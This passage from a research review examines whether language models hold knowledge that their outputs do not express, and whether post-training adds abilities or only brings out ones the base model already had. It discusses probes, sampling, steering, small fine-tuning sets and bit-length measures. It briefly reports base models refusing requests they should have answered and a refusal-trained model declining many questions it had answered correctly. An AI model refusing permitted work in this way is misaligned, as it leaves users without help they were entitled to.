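Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their own experiments support this for logic checks. For facts, there is a direct objection in the way Gekhman and colleagues measured the gap. K counts how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question. If a model leans toward "true" by the same amount c for every answer, then

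s(right) + c > s(wrong) + c exactly when s(right) > s(wrong)

The offset cancels, so moving the threshold can't change K. Converting the scores to probabilities doesn't change K either, because a higher logit margin always means a higher probability. Rounding is a small exception, because an offset that pushes many scores close to 1 could create ties, like the one between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", and so lower K.

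P(True) is also very close to the YES-NO margin, since both come from asking the model to judge a proposed answer. The probe still had a higher K than P(True) on factual questions, and a constant offset can't explain that difference.

The probe's lead could come from an offset that varies between answers. For instance, a model might be more likely to answer "true" when the proposed company is famous. That bias would lower the K of P(True), and a probe trained on right and wrong answers to about 2,000 questions could learn to correct for it. The three output scores in the study had no fitted parameters, so they could not. A fairer comparison would be to train a small classifier on the output scores with the same labels and see how much of the probe's lead remained. Surface cues that the word classifiers missed could also contribute to the lead. If neither explained it, the case for hidden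 knowledge would be much stronger.

### Right answers with substantial probability

A model can also give substantial probability to a right answer and still write a wrong one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) added up the probability of every token that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In one example, where the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model gave "Saint", "St" and "C" about half the probability combined. But "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, had 31 percent, more than any one of the three, so picking the most probable token produced "Mos".

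Across nine post-trained models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, 16 to 47 percent of wrong answers came with a probability of at least 20 percent on tokens that could begin the correct answer, and the share rose with model size. These figures probably overstate how often the model nearly gave the correct answer. In about four fifths of these cases, its answer began with such a token and then went wrong, as in "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is poor evidence that the model was about to name Adam Smith. The clearer cases, in which the answer began with some other token, made up about 3 to 10 percent of all wrong answers.

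In those clearer cases, the probability of the wrong first token rose with model size in the post-trained models, from 31 to 57 percent in the Qwen family. In base models it stayed near 30 percent. This fits the suggestion that post-training concentrates probability on one answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Yeom and colleagues also tested how well two measures predict whether base and post-trained models will answer multiple-choice questions correctly. A probe's AUC was 0.08 higher for the post-trained models than for the base models, while the AUC for the probability of the right option was 0.29 higher. They conclude that post-training changes the output more than the hidden states. However, some of the larger difference must come from format. If a model answers immediately, the probability of the right option nearly determines whether its answer is right, but base models often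 generate filler first, which makes this probability less predictive.

Competition for probability between different wordings of an answer can't explain the probe's lead over P(True) in Gekhman and colleagues' study. P(True) judges each proposed answer in a separate prompt, so "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" don't have to share probability.

### Recall and truth

A probe may detect whether the model has recalled something rather than whether its answer is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted two models' wrong answers by how much each answer depended on the subject of the question. If a model wrongly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is probably drawing on a real association between Obama and Chicago. If it gives a birthplace for someone obscure, it may just be naming a likely city.

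They distinguished these errors by blocking later tokens from attending to the subject's tokens and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average change for right answers. The next table gives the AUCs for separating each kind of error from right answers in Llama 3 8B.

| What the classifier reads | Errors not associated with the subject | Associated errors |
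|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For errors without a strong association, page views do nearly as well as the probe, without any access to the model. A high AUC on a mixed set of questions may therefore mean little more than that the model answers questions about famous subjects correctly. A subject's fame can't explain a lead in K, because all the answers to a question have the same subject.

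The associated errors resemble the popular misconceptions that make the gap between representation and expression interesting. The probe was much weaker on these errors, so Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect recall. The probe still did better than the probability of the answer, which was no better than guessing. That probability seems to miss a little information, but the researchers didn't test P(True), which might have recovered it.

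Llama was also trained to refuse when it was about to make an error. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors and 1,000 right answers, it refused 82 percent of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but also 29.5 percent of the questions it had been getting right. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33 percent of new questions that led to associated errors. If Llama represented associated errors as false in an easily usable form, this training should have worked better.

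### Truth that depends on wording

A world representation should also persist when the wording changes. Earlier tests had trained a probe on one dataset and tried it on another, so a failure could have come from the probe. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead rewrote true and false statements and trained new probes on each altered version. They added typos and stray punctuation, imitated the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated the statements into French and Spanish.

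A linear probe, a more flexible probe and P(True) with six worked examples in its prompt all reached an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the original version of one set of simple statements. The output probabilities therefore separated true from false nearly as well as the probes did on these easy statements.

All three scores fell as the altered text became less probable to the model. P(True) fell most steeply, with a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes. Unusual wording may therefore widen the gap between hidden states and output, while making the truth harder to read from both. The decline was about as steep for questions the model normally answered correctly as for the full set.

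Some of the changes may have removed information instead of only disguising it. A typo in a name can make a fact hard for a person to identify too, and Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some alterations are unnatural. The translation result is harder to explain this way, because translation lowered the flexible probe's AUC considerably even though the model assigned the translated text no lower a probability. But negation had no effect on the retrained probe. These results are consistent with a language model that represents many facts in a form partly tied to familiar wording, which is weaker than the model of the world behind the text that Sutskever described.

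### Realigning knowledge and prediction

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested whether changing a model's hidden states could make its choices match those of a knowledge probe, a linear probe trained to predict the correct option. They also trained a second linear probe, the prediction probe, on the same hidden states to predict which option the model would choose.

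The gap varied greatly between benchmarks. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. BBQ-Age tests for stereotypes about age, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

| Benchmark | Model's accuracy | Knowledge probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | +19.6 points |
| BBQ-Age | 59.9% | +29.3 points |
| Grade-school mathematics | 32.6% | +4.1 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.0% | +0.2 points |
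| MMLU, social sciences | 74.0% | −0.6 points |

On the last two, a probe trained on labels found almost nothing beyond what the model's choices already expressed. The large gaps appear where the right answer may depend on a convention of the benchmark. About half of the BBQ questions, for example, don't give enough information to answer, so the right option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in 13 to 27 percent of cases, and the knowledge probe chose it in 38 to 51 percent. The probe may have learned from its labels to choose it more often.

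Park and colleagues then adjusted the hidden state h during generation with a method called KAPPA. It finds the new state h′ that is closest to h and satisfies

prediction probe's scores for h′ = knowledge probe's scores for h

On TruthfulQA, this adjustment raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7 to 73.5 percent, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3. Qwen2.5 7B gained less, from 58.8 to 64.1 percent, although its probe reached 80.1. The adjustment changed the answers, so the models use the part of the hidden state that the method edits. This is better evidence than a probe score alone, but it doesn't prove that the models already represented which option was true, because the knowledge probe's labels could have supplied some of the correction.

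KAPPA does more than apply a threshold shift earlier in the network. Its adjustment depends on the question, and its directions were about 65 to 70 degrees from those that directly set the logits of the answer symbols. But Park and colleagues didn't compare it with a fitted offset for each option, so we can't tell how much of the gain on TruthfulQA or BBQ required access to the hidden states.

In another test, Qwen2.5 wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA instead of choosing from options. Adjusting one layer raised its accuracy from 41.7 to 44.2 percent, about the same gain as when it chose from options. The gain is small, but a bias toward particular option symbols can't explain it.

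## Getting useful answers from a pretrained model without changing its weights

Researchers can try to get better answers from a base model by changing only the prompt, how tokens are chosen, or the hidden states during generation, without changing its weights or correcting its answers with a probe trained on labels. If the model then answers well, post-training can't have given it the ability. But this inference fails if the prompt or the method of choosing tokens supplied the missing ability.

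### Comparing a base model and a tuned one token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how often a base model would have chosen the same token as its post-trained version. The post-trained model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the post-trained model's next token.

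The base model ranked that token first 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent. Most of the remaining tokens set the tone or structure of the answer, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". The informative words usually came first in both rankings. In one answer about dogs, these included "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the breed's size.

This comparison makes the base model's task easier, because it is given the tuned model's answer up to each token it predicts. After "Thank you for asking! The", an answer should obviously follow, and the two models did differ most near the start. A small share of tokens can also matter a great deal. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, point out that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves, yet working out which moves to change,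 and how, could be very complicated.

### Three examples in a prompt

Lin and colleagues therefore tested whether a prompt could replace post-training. Their prompt, URIAL, is about 1,000 tokens long and contains a general description of a helpful assistant and three fixed examples. The example answers restate the question in a friendly way, list the main points, and end with a summary. GPT-4 scored the helpfulness, factual accuracy, and other qualities of the models' answers to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT scored the safety of their answers to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

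| Base model | Request in a simple template | With URIAL | Official post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The examples are about renewable energy, a police interrogation and a friend who stole some money, so they can't contain the answers to 1,000 other requests. Three different examples gave Mistral almost the same average, 4.64. The facts in the answers must have come from the base model.

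It is less clear how much the answers themselves improved. Llama 2 7B scored 3.56 for factual accuracy with plain examples and 4.16 with URIAL. The answers may have become more accurate, or GPT-4 may have given them higher scores because they were better organised. The URIAL prompt also includes a careful reply to a question about torturing someone, and Llama's safety score rose from 1.97 with plain examples to 4.29 with URIAL. The base model must have been able to recognise harmful requests to apply that example elsewhere, but the prompt demonstrated how to respond to them.

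*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, and found weaker results. Base models with the prompt were competitive on the first turn, but nearly all of them scored below their official post-trained versions. The exceptions were Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, the two models that had outscored their post-trained versions in the original study. The base models did much worse on the second turn, perhaps because URIAL's examples contain only one exchange each. Lin and colleagues also say coding and mathematics may still require tuning.

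### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues used something much simpler than a prompt. They wrote three rules that add a score r to the logit of each token, which changes the probabilities as follows:

p(token | text) ∝ p_base(token | text) × exp(r)

- The token that ends the response gains 0.06 for every token already written.
- Fifteen tokens have fixed scores. For example, "I" gets −5, "should" gets −6, and list markers get +1.
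- Every token that has already appeared in the response gets −1.5.

A score of −5 makes "I" about 148 times less likely relative to a token with no score. The researchers penalised it because the base model tended to use such words to refuse requests it should have answered. After 100 tokens, the first rule makes ending the response about 400 times more likely.

A language model judged answers from Llama 2 7B, with and without the rules, against answers from a copy fine-tuned on the roughly 1,000 examples that Zhou and colleagues had collected for LIMA. It preferred the base model's answers 2.4 percent of the time without the rules and 24.4 percent of the time with them, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. Removing any one rule reduced the 24.4 percent win rate to between 10 and 16 percent.

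These rules contain no facts and take no account of what the user asked, apart from the text so far. The increase is therefore strong evidence that some of the base model's failures come from repeating itself, not stopping, or starting the wrong way. Four worked examples had a similar effect on Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers, mostly by moving a threshold. But the model with the rules still lost three quarters of the comparisons, and Hewitt and colleagues say that only one of the three sample answers they print is really good. They also tuned the rules on 56 other requests, so the rules contain some information about how this model tends to respond.

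A related test measured whether base models connect requests with suitable responses. For each request, it compared the probability a model gave to the real response with the probability it gave to a response to a different request. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave the real response the higher probability 80.4 percent of the time, and the fine-tuned version did so 77.4 percent of the time. A model could often pass by matching the topic, so the results don't show that it can identify the right answer. They are consistent with the idea that fine-tuning makes answers in general more probable and leaves the link between request and answer largely unchanged.

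### Sampling whole answers

Prompts and output rules work best on tone and format. Reasoning is a harder case for the argument that post-training only makes existing abilities usable, because reinforcement learning can produce large gains on mathematics. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get similar gains from base models by favouring answers that the model already considers probable. If p(x) is the probability of a whole answer x, they aim to sample from

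π(x) = p(x)^α / [sum of p(x′)^α over all answers x′], with α > 1

The power distribution raises the probability of each answer to the power α, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. When α is 4, the value used in the paper, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but only one token at a time. Suppose a model can start a solution with "Let" or "So". "Let" has one continuation, which gives a whole solution with a probability of 0.4. "So" has three continuations, each giving a solution with a probability of 0.2, so the model starts with "So" 60 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first token, which gives weights of 0.16 for "Let" and 0.36 for "So", and the model picks "So" 69 percent of the time. The power distribution with α = 2 squares the probabilities of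 whole solutions instead. "Let" still gets 0.16, but "So" gets only 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so 57 percent of samples start with "Let". The power distribution therefore favours a first step that leads to one very probable solution over a step that leads to many less probable ones.

No one can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution by repeated revision:

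1. The model writes a block of up to 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The software compares the two versions and accepts the new one with probability min(1, [p(new)^α q(old)] / [p(old)^α q(new)]), where q is the probability of writing that version during such a rewrite.
4. After ten attempts at revision, the model moves on to the next block.

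They compared this with models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
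| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 86 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning for both models. Lowering the temperature alone recovered 54 to 67 percent, so a better sampling setting can provide much of what reinforcement learning seems to add. The higher scores on HumanEval are less impressive, because the reinforcement learning had covered only mathematics. Karan and Du also report large gains for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but that model had already been post-trained, so its results provide little evidence about base models.

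The software has no access to the correct answers, so it can't be supplying them. It does add computation, generating almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. The model could evidently reach many of these solutions before post-training, but a single sample at the default temperature would often miss them.

### Why more probable answers help, and where this stops

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the power distribution isn't what makes Karan and Du's method work. They found that at high values of α, the method accepts almost no revisions except those that raise the probability of the text. It behaves like a simple search for probable answers and doesn't come close to its target distribution.

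They then tried an even simpler search, which generates 16 drafts at once and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 70.0 percent on MATH500, compared with 63.1 for sampling at a low temperature. *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster way of approximating the power distribution, scored 70.6 in the same test. On GPQA, the simple search did slightly worse than low-temperature sampling, which no method beat by as much as a point.

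Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to match the power distribution more closely. Although this changes the weights, it is a useful test of whether the distribution is worth aiming for. The Qwen base model collapsed into overly short answers. A short answer's probability is the product of fewer token probabilities, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each are about 37 times as probable as 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. In the power distribution with α = 4, that ratio rises to almost two million. The samplers avoid this collapse because they don't reach the power distribution they are meant to sample from.

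The evidence supports the claim that a base model's more probable solutions are more often right, but not that reinforcement learning only sharpens probabilities. Other ways of combining samples can also do well. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports that, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, taking the most common final answer from many samples beat the model trained by reinforcement learning on MATH500.

Power sampling does much worse on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three newer pairs of models and found that power sampling recovered only 18 to 27 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's result comes from the baseline, since Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from a temperature of 0.6, which already favours probable tokens. On AIME, a difficult competition for high-school students,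 power sampling did not consistently help. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 9.6 percent of the 2024 problems with it and 10.0 percent without it, while the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 23.1 percent.

The sampler may be unable to handle long solutions. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12 to 22 percent. The base model could therefore still have the ability to solve these problems, even though this kind of search hasn't elicited it.

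### Steering a base model with help from a tuned one

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, intervened in the hidden states instead. A thinking model is one that post-training has taught to write out long reasoning before it answers. Venhoff and colleagues asked whether a base model can already do the steps of that reasoning, such as checking a result or backtracking, and only needs to learn when to use them.

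First, they collected reasoning from a thinking model and averaged its hidden states over each sentence. A small network called a sparse autoencoder sorted these averages into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step. Next, they ran the same text through the base model and found the places where the two models preferred different next tokens. They trained one direction for each category, which they added to the base model's hidden state about a third of the way through its layers:

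h′ = h + c × v

Here h is the hidden state, v is the direction for the chosen category, and c is a strength that another small network predicts. Training adjusted v and c so that the base model, whose weights stayed fixed, assigned a higher probability to the thinking model's next token.

During generation, both models read the same text. If they agree on the next token, the software writes it. If they disagree, the thinking model's hidden state determines the category. The software then adds that category's direction to the base model's hidden state, and the base model chooses the token. The table shows some results on MATH500.

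| Base model | How the thinking model learned | Base | Steered | Thinking model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

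Steering recovered about 76 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning across three mathematics tests and four pairs of models. It changed the hidden state at only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. For thinking models that had been fine-tuned on another model's reasoning, steering recovered only about a tenth of the gain. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while fine-tuning on another model's reasoning teaches new steps. They acknowledge that the second result could also mean their method failed to find the right directions.

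The base model reached the 76 percent with help from the thinking model, which supplied the training targets for the directions and, during generation, helped determine when to steer and selected the category each time. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, steering with the thinking model's categories recovered about 77 percent of the gap on MATH500 and a set of grade-school problems, but only 20 to 28 percent with categories picked at random. Steering with random directions made the answers worse than the base model's unsteered answers.

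A handful of directions can't contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, so much of the ability to solve them must come from the base model. But knowing when to check a result is arguably part of being able to reason. If reinforcement learning taught the model when to check, it added an ability, even if the base model could already do each step.

### How much the tuned model's choices contribute

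Zhang and colleagues measured the value of such choices more directly by letting a model tuned with reinforcement learning write a few of the tokens. They used the tuned model's top token wherever it differed from the base model's. The base model wrote the rest, about 96 percent of the text. On 120 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the tuned model's 19.3 percent.

The tuned model always started with "Alright", so the base model was also made to start with that word and then continue alone. Although the word has no mathematical content, the base model's accuracy rose to 13.2 percent, an increase of about a third of the full gain. This is the clearest sign in the study of an ability that a small cue can bring out.

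The rest of the gain was harder to reproduce. The tuned model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" into the base model's solutions by a fixed rule reduced accuracy to 4.5 percent. In the successful solutions the researchers examined, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary content words, and words such as "Wait" were rare. With the same opening but its own top token at the points of disagreement, the base model reached only 14.7 percent accuracy.

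The base model's uncertainty shows where help would be useful. A classifier that used mainly the base model's output probabilities found the positions where the two models differed most, with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98. But the base model could not reliably choose the right token at those positions. Venhoff and colleagues' title therefore seems to overstate slightly what the base model can do, at least on hard problems, because it needed help with what to write as well as when.

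### What a base model may already have read

None of these methods can show that an ability came from predicting ordinary text. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instructions and responses in pretraining data. Training a base model on these is close to fine-tuning it on examples, even though its developers call it all pretraining.

The effect of "Alright" may have such an origin. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tests this kind of explanation by editing training data and retraining models to see how associations in the data create an opening word's effect. It also reports that an opening chosen for mathematics made refusals of unsafe requests more selective. That would make sense if the word signals a document in which a careful assistant is answering, much as "A:" signals that an answer comes next.

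Hewitt and colleagues partly addressed the problem by including an early version of OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately added instruction data. It ranked the real response to a request higher 74.5 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 74.3 percent afterward, so that result doesn't seem to depend on such data. But they tried their three rules only on Llama 2, and they had no assurance that its developers had not deliberately added instruction data.

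Nearly all the reasoning results come from Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math is a specialized mathematics model, and its pretraining data included many worked solutions. Its gains from better sampling are still evidence that the ability didn't come from post-training, but they are weaker evidence about what models learn from the web in general. Repeating the sampling and steering experiments on a model pretrained on a public dataset, with chat transcripts and worked solutions removed, would help distinguish what models learn from such material from what they learn from other web text.

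## How much information fine-tuning has to add

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike a prompt or a sampling method, so the model may have learned the ability being tested during fine-tuning. The argument that fine-tuning only brings out existing abilities therefore depends on how little information the training added. Early studies measured this by counting examples, while newer ones count bits, which puts a prompt, a training set and a change to the weights on the same scale.

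### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested the superficial alignment hypothesis by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They called the resulting model LIMA. They took about three quarters of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the rest themselves in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43 percent of cases against GPT-4, 58 percent against Google's Bard, and 65 percent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

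A few examples of the right kind made a large difference. LIMA's training set contained only single-exchange conversations, and in ten longer test conversations 45 percent of its replies were excellent. Adding 30 sample conversations raised this to 76 percent. Thirty conversations seem too few to teach a model to converse, so they appear to have elicited an ability it already had. By contrast, training a smaller model on up to 16 times as many examples from a single source did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of its answers, which stayed flat.

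Like InstructGPT's ratings, these ratings can improve without any change in the model's knowledge. The 1,000 examples also contain a lot of text, about 750,000 tokens, which is roughly the length of *War and Peace*.

### Accuracy keeps rising after style has settled

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with right answers instead. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of examples and tested them on school mathematics, coding, precise instructions, and questions that take several steps to answer. The scores followed a power law:

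P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. This growth must eventually stop because no score can pass 100 percent, but the scores were still rising with several thousand examples.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o then chose between the two models' answers.

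| Training examples | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: preferred | Multi-step questions: accuracy | Multi-step questions: preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA's | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
| From the task | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

In mathematics, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong, apparently because that model wrote like a chatbot. GPT-4o's preferences did agree with accuracy on multi-step questions, but a high preference score can't show that a model can solve a problem.

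To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes continued to fall. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They also note that the total number of mistakes in mathematics tracks reasoning mistakes more closely (r² of 0.98) than formatting mistakes (0.93). The separate curves for each type of mistake are more persuasive than this comparison, which is weak evidence because it uses only four amounts of training and both correlations are very high.

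Fewer reasoning mistakes could mean that the model learned to reason better, or that it now more consistently uses a method it already had. The experiment doesn't show which, but it does rule out the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which a few examples teach the format and the full ability appears at once.

### Changing only the choice of token

If post-training only changed how a model selects its words, it should be possible to leave most of the network unchanged. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues retrained only a base model's final table of weights, which turns the top hidden state into logits, to imitate the output probabilities of the model's official post-trained version. They kept every layer fixed, so the base model computed the same hidden states as before for any given text.

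| Model | Mathematics: base | New output table | Post-trained | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 38% |

The new table eliminated the most harmful responses in both Llama models, as the official post-training had. In mathematics, it recovered only part of the gain from post-training. One problem was to find the total cost of some pastries, which the post-trained model correctly gave as $694. The base model added up the prices without multiplying them by the quantities. With the new table, it set out the right steps and reached $204 + $160 + $330, but gave the total as $894.

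The TruthfulQA results bear on the puzzle of GPT-4's scores. In Llama 2 7B, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 34 to 66 percent with the new output table, against 68 percent for the post-trained model. Nearly all of the post-trained model's gain was therefore possible without changing the hidden states for a given text. This doesn't show that the base model already represented the truth, because the new table may have learned a cautious way of answering that suits this test. The table has about 131 million weights, and Chen and colleagues trained it partly on other TruthfulQA questions, so it has the same weakness as a probe.

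### Measuring a task by its shortest program

An output table with 131 million weights is shallow in one sense and very large in another. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, replaces such intuitions with a single quantity. A task consists of a set of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity at a score δ is

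C(task, δ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ

A program that solved 90 percent of school mathematics problems on its own would have to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The researchers then let the program load a language model's weights, written θ, without counting their size:

C(task, δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ using θ

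The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. Under the hypothesis, the first length is large and the second is small for many tasks of practical interest.

To get actual numbers, Vergara-Browne and colleagues turned the usual ways of adapting a model into Python programs. The length of each program is the size of its script plus the size of whatever the script has to carry:

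- A prompt program carries a prompt, compressed using the model's own predictions. A token to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 costs about ten.
- A data program carries training examples, compressed in the same way. It unpacks a batch, trains the model on it, and then unpacks the next batch.
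- An adapter program carries new weights. The common method LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to selected layers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the thinnest possible pair contains 8,192 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes 131,072 bits.

By this measure, text that the model already predicts well contains less information than new facts do. If a model assigns equal probability to 67,200 possible birth dates for an invented person, the correct date carries about 16 bits. LIMA's training set has 1,000 examples, but they would contain about 1.5 million bits if their tokens averaged 2 bits each under the base model.

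### A few hundred bytes for school mathematics

The study tested three base models with public training data: SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo3. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the unadapted models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2 percent.

Most of those bits are the Python script. A script that runs the unadapted model takes 2,952 bits, so the adaptation adds about 1,400, which is too few to specify 90 birth dates. That can't contain much instruction in mathematics, but it could easily show the model what an answer looks like and prompt it to work through the problem first.

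This is the clearest evidence so far that fine-tuning or prompting can add very little information and still produce a large gain. The gain overstates the change in ability, though, since a base model may score 2.6 percent because it doesn't answer in the expected form. The translation baseline is more informative. With a program of 3,992 bits, Olmo3-7B's BLEU score for translating English into French rose from 22.6 to 34.4. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

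The last few points of accuracy take many more bits. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 percent on GSM8K with a program of 1.2 million bits, the size of a typical image file. That program was about 275 times as long as the one that scored six points lower, and even the longest programs hardly improved on its score. Prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest.

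Smaller models needed more information. Olmo3-7B's best score on GSM8K, 67.6 percent, took about 5 million bits. A short program could improve SmolLM3, but its best score, 58.4 percent, took about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, enough to replace roughly all its weights. "Just a few kilobytes" is therefore a fair description of much of the adaptation, particularly for the largest model, but not of what it takes to reach the highest score.

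A short program can also be hard to find. The measure counts only the finished program, not the search that produced it, so an adapter could be trained on 395,000 mathematics problems and still be measured only by its final weights. A small number of bits also doesn't prove that fine-tuning added nothing important. The rule for carrying digits in addition fits in one sentence, but a model that lacked the rule would gain a real ability by learning it.

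### What changes after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on randomly initialized and post-trained versions of the models. With random weights, no program got Olmo3-7B above 1.1 percent on GSM8K, compared with 67.6 percent after pretraining. Adapting the model evidently depends on what it learned in pretraining.

Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed programs of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions such as "do not use commas". After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The researchers describe this as a collapse in complexity. A user of the post-trained model no longer has to supply millions of bits, because they are already in its weights. This gives the word "elicitation" a measurable meaning and fits the view that post-training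 makes abilities accessible.

The same experiment contains evidence that post-training also adds ability. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose from 58.4 percent before post-training to 82.8 percent after it. No adaptation of the pretrained model came close to the higher score, including one that retrained every weight on a large set of mathematics problems. If post-training only made the base model's existing abilities easier to reach, the best score should have stayed about the same.

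Both effects are uncertain, partly because all the program lengths are upper bounds. No one can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. A better search might have taken the pretrained SmolLM3 past 58.4 percent, or taken Olmo3-7B to its best score in far fewer than 5 million bits. The post-training data for both models also included material from the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval. A model already trained on such material will need little further adaptation, so part of the collapse may be specific to these two tests.

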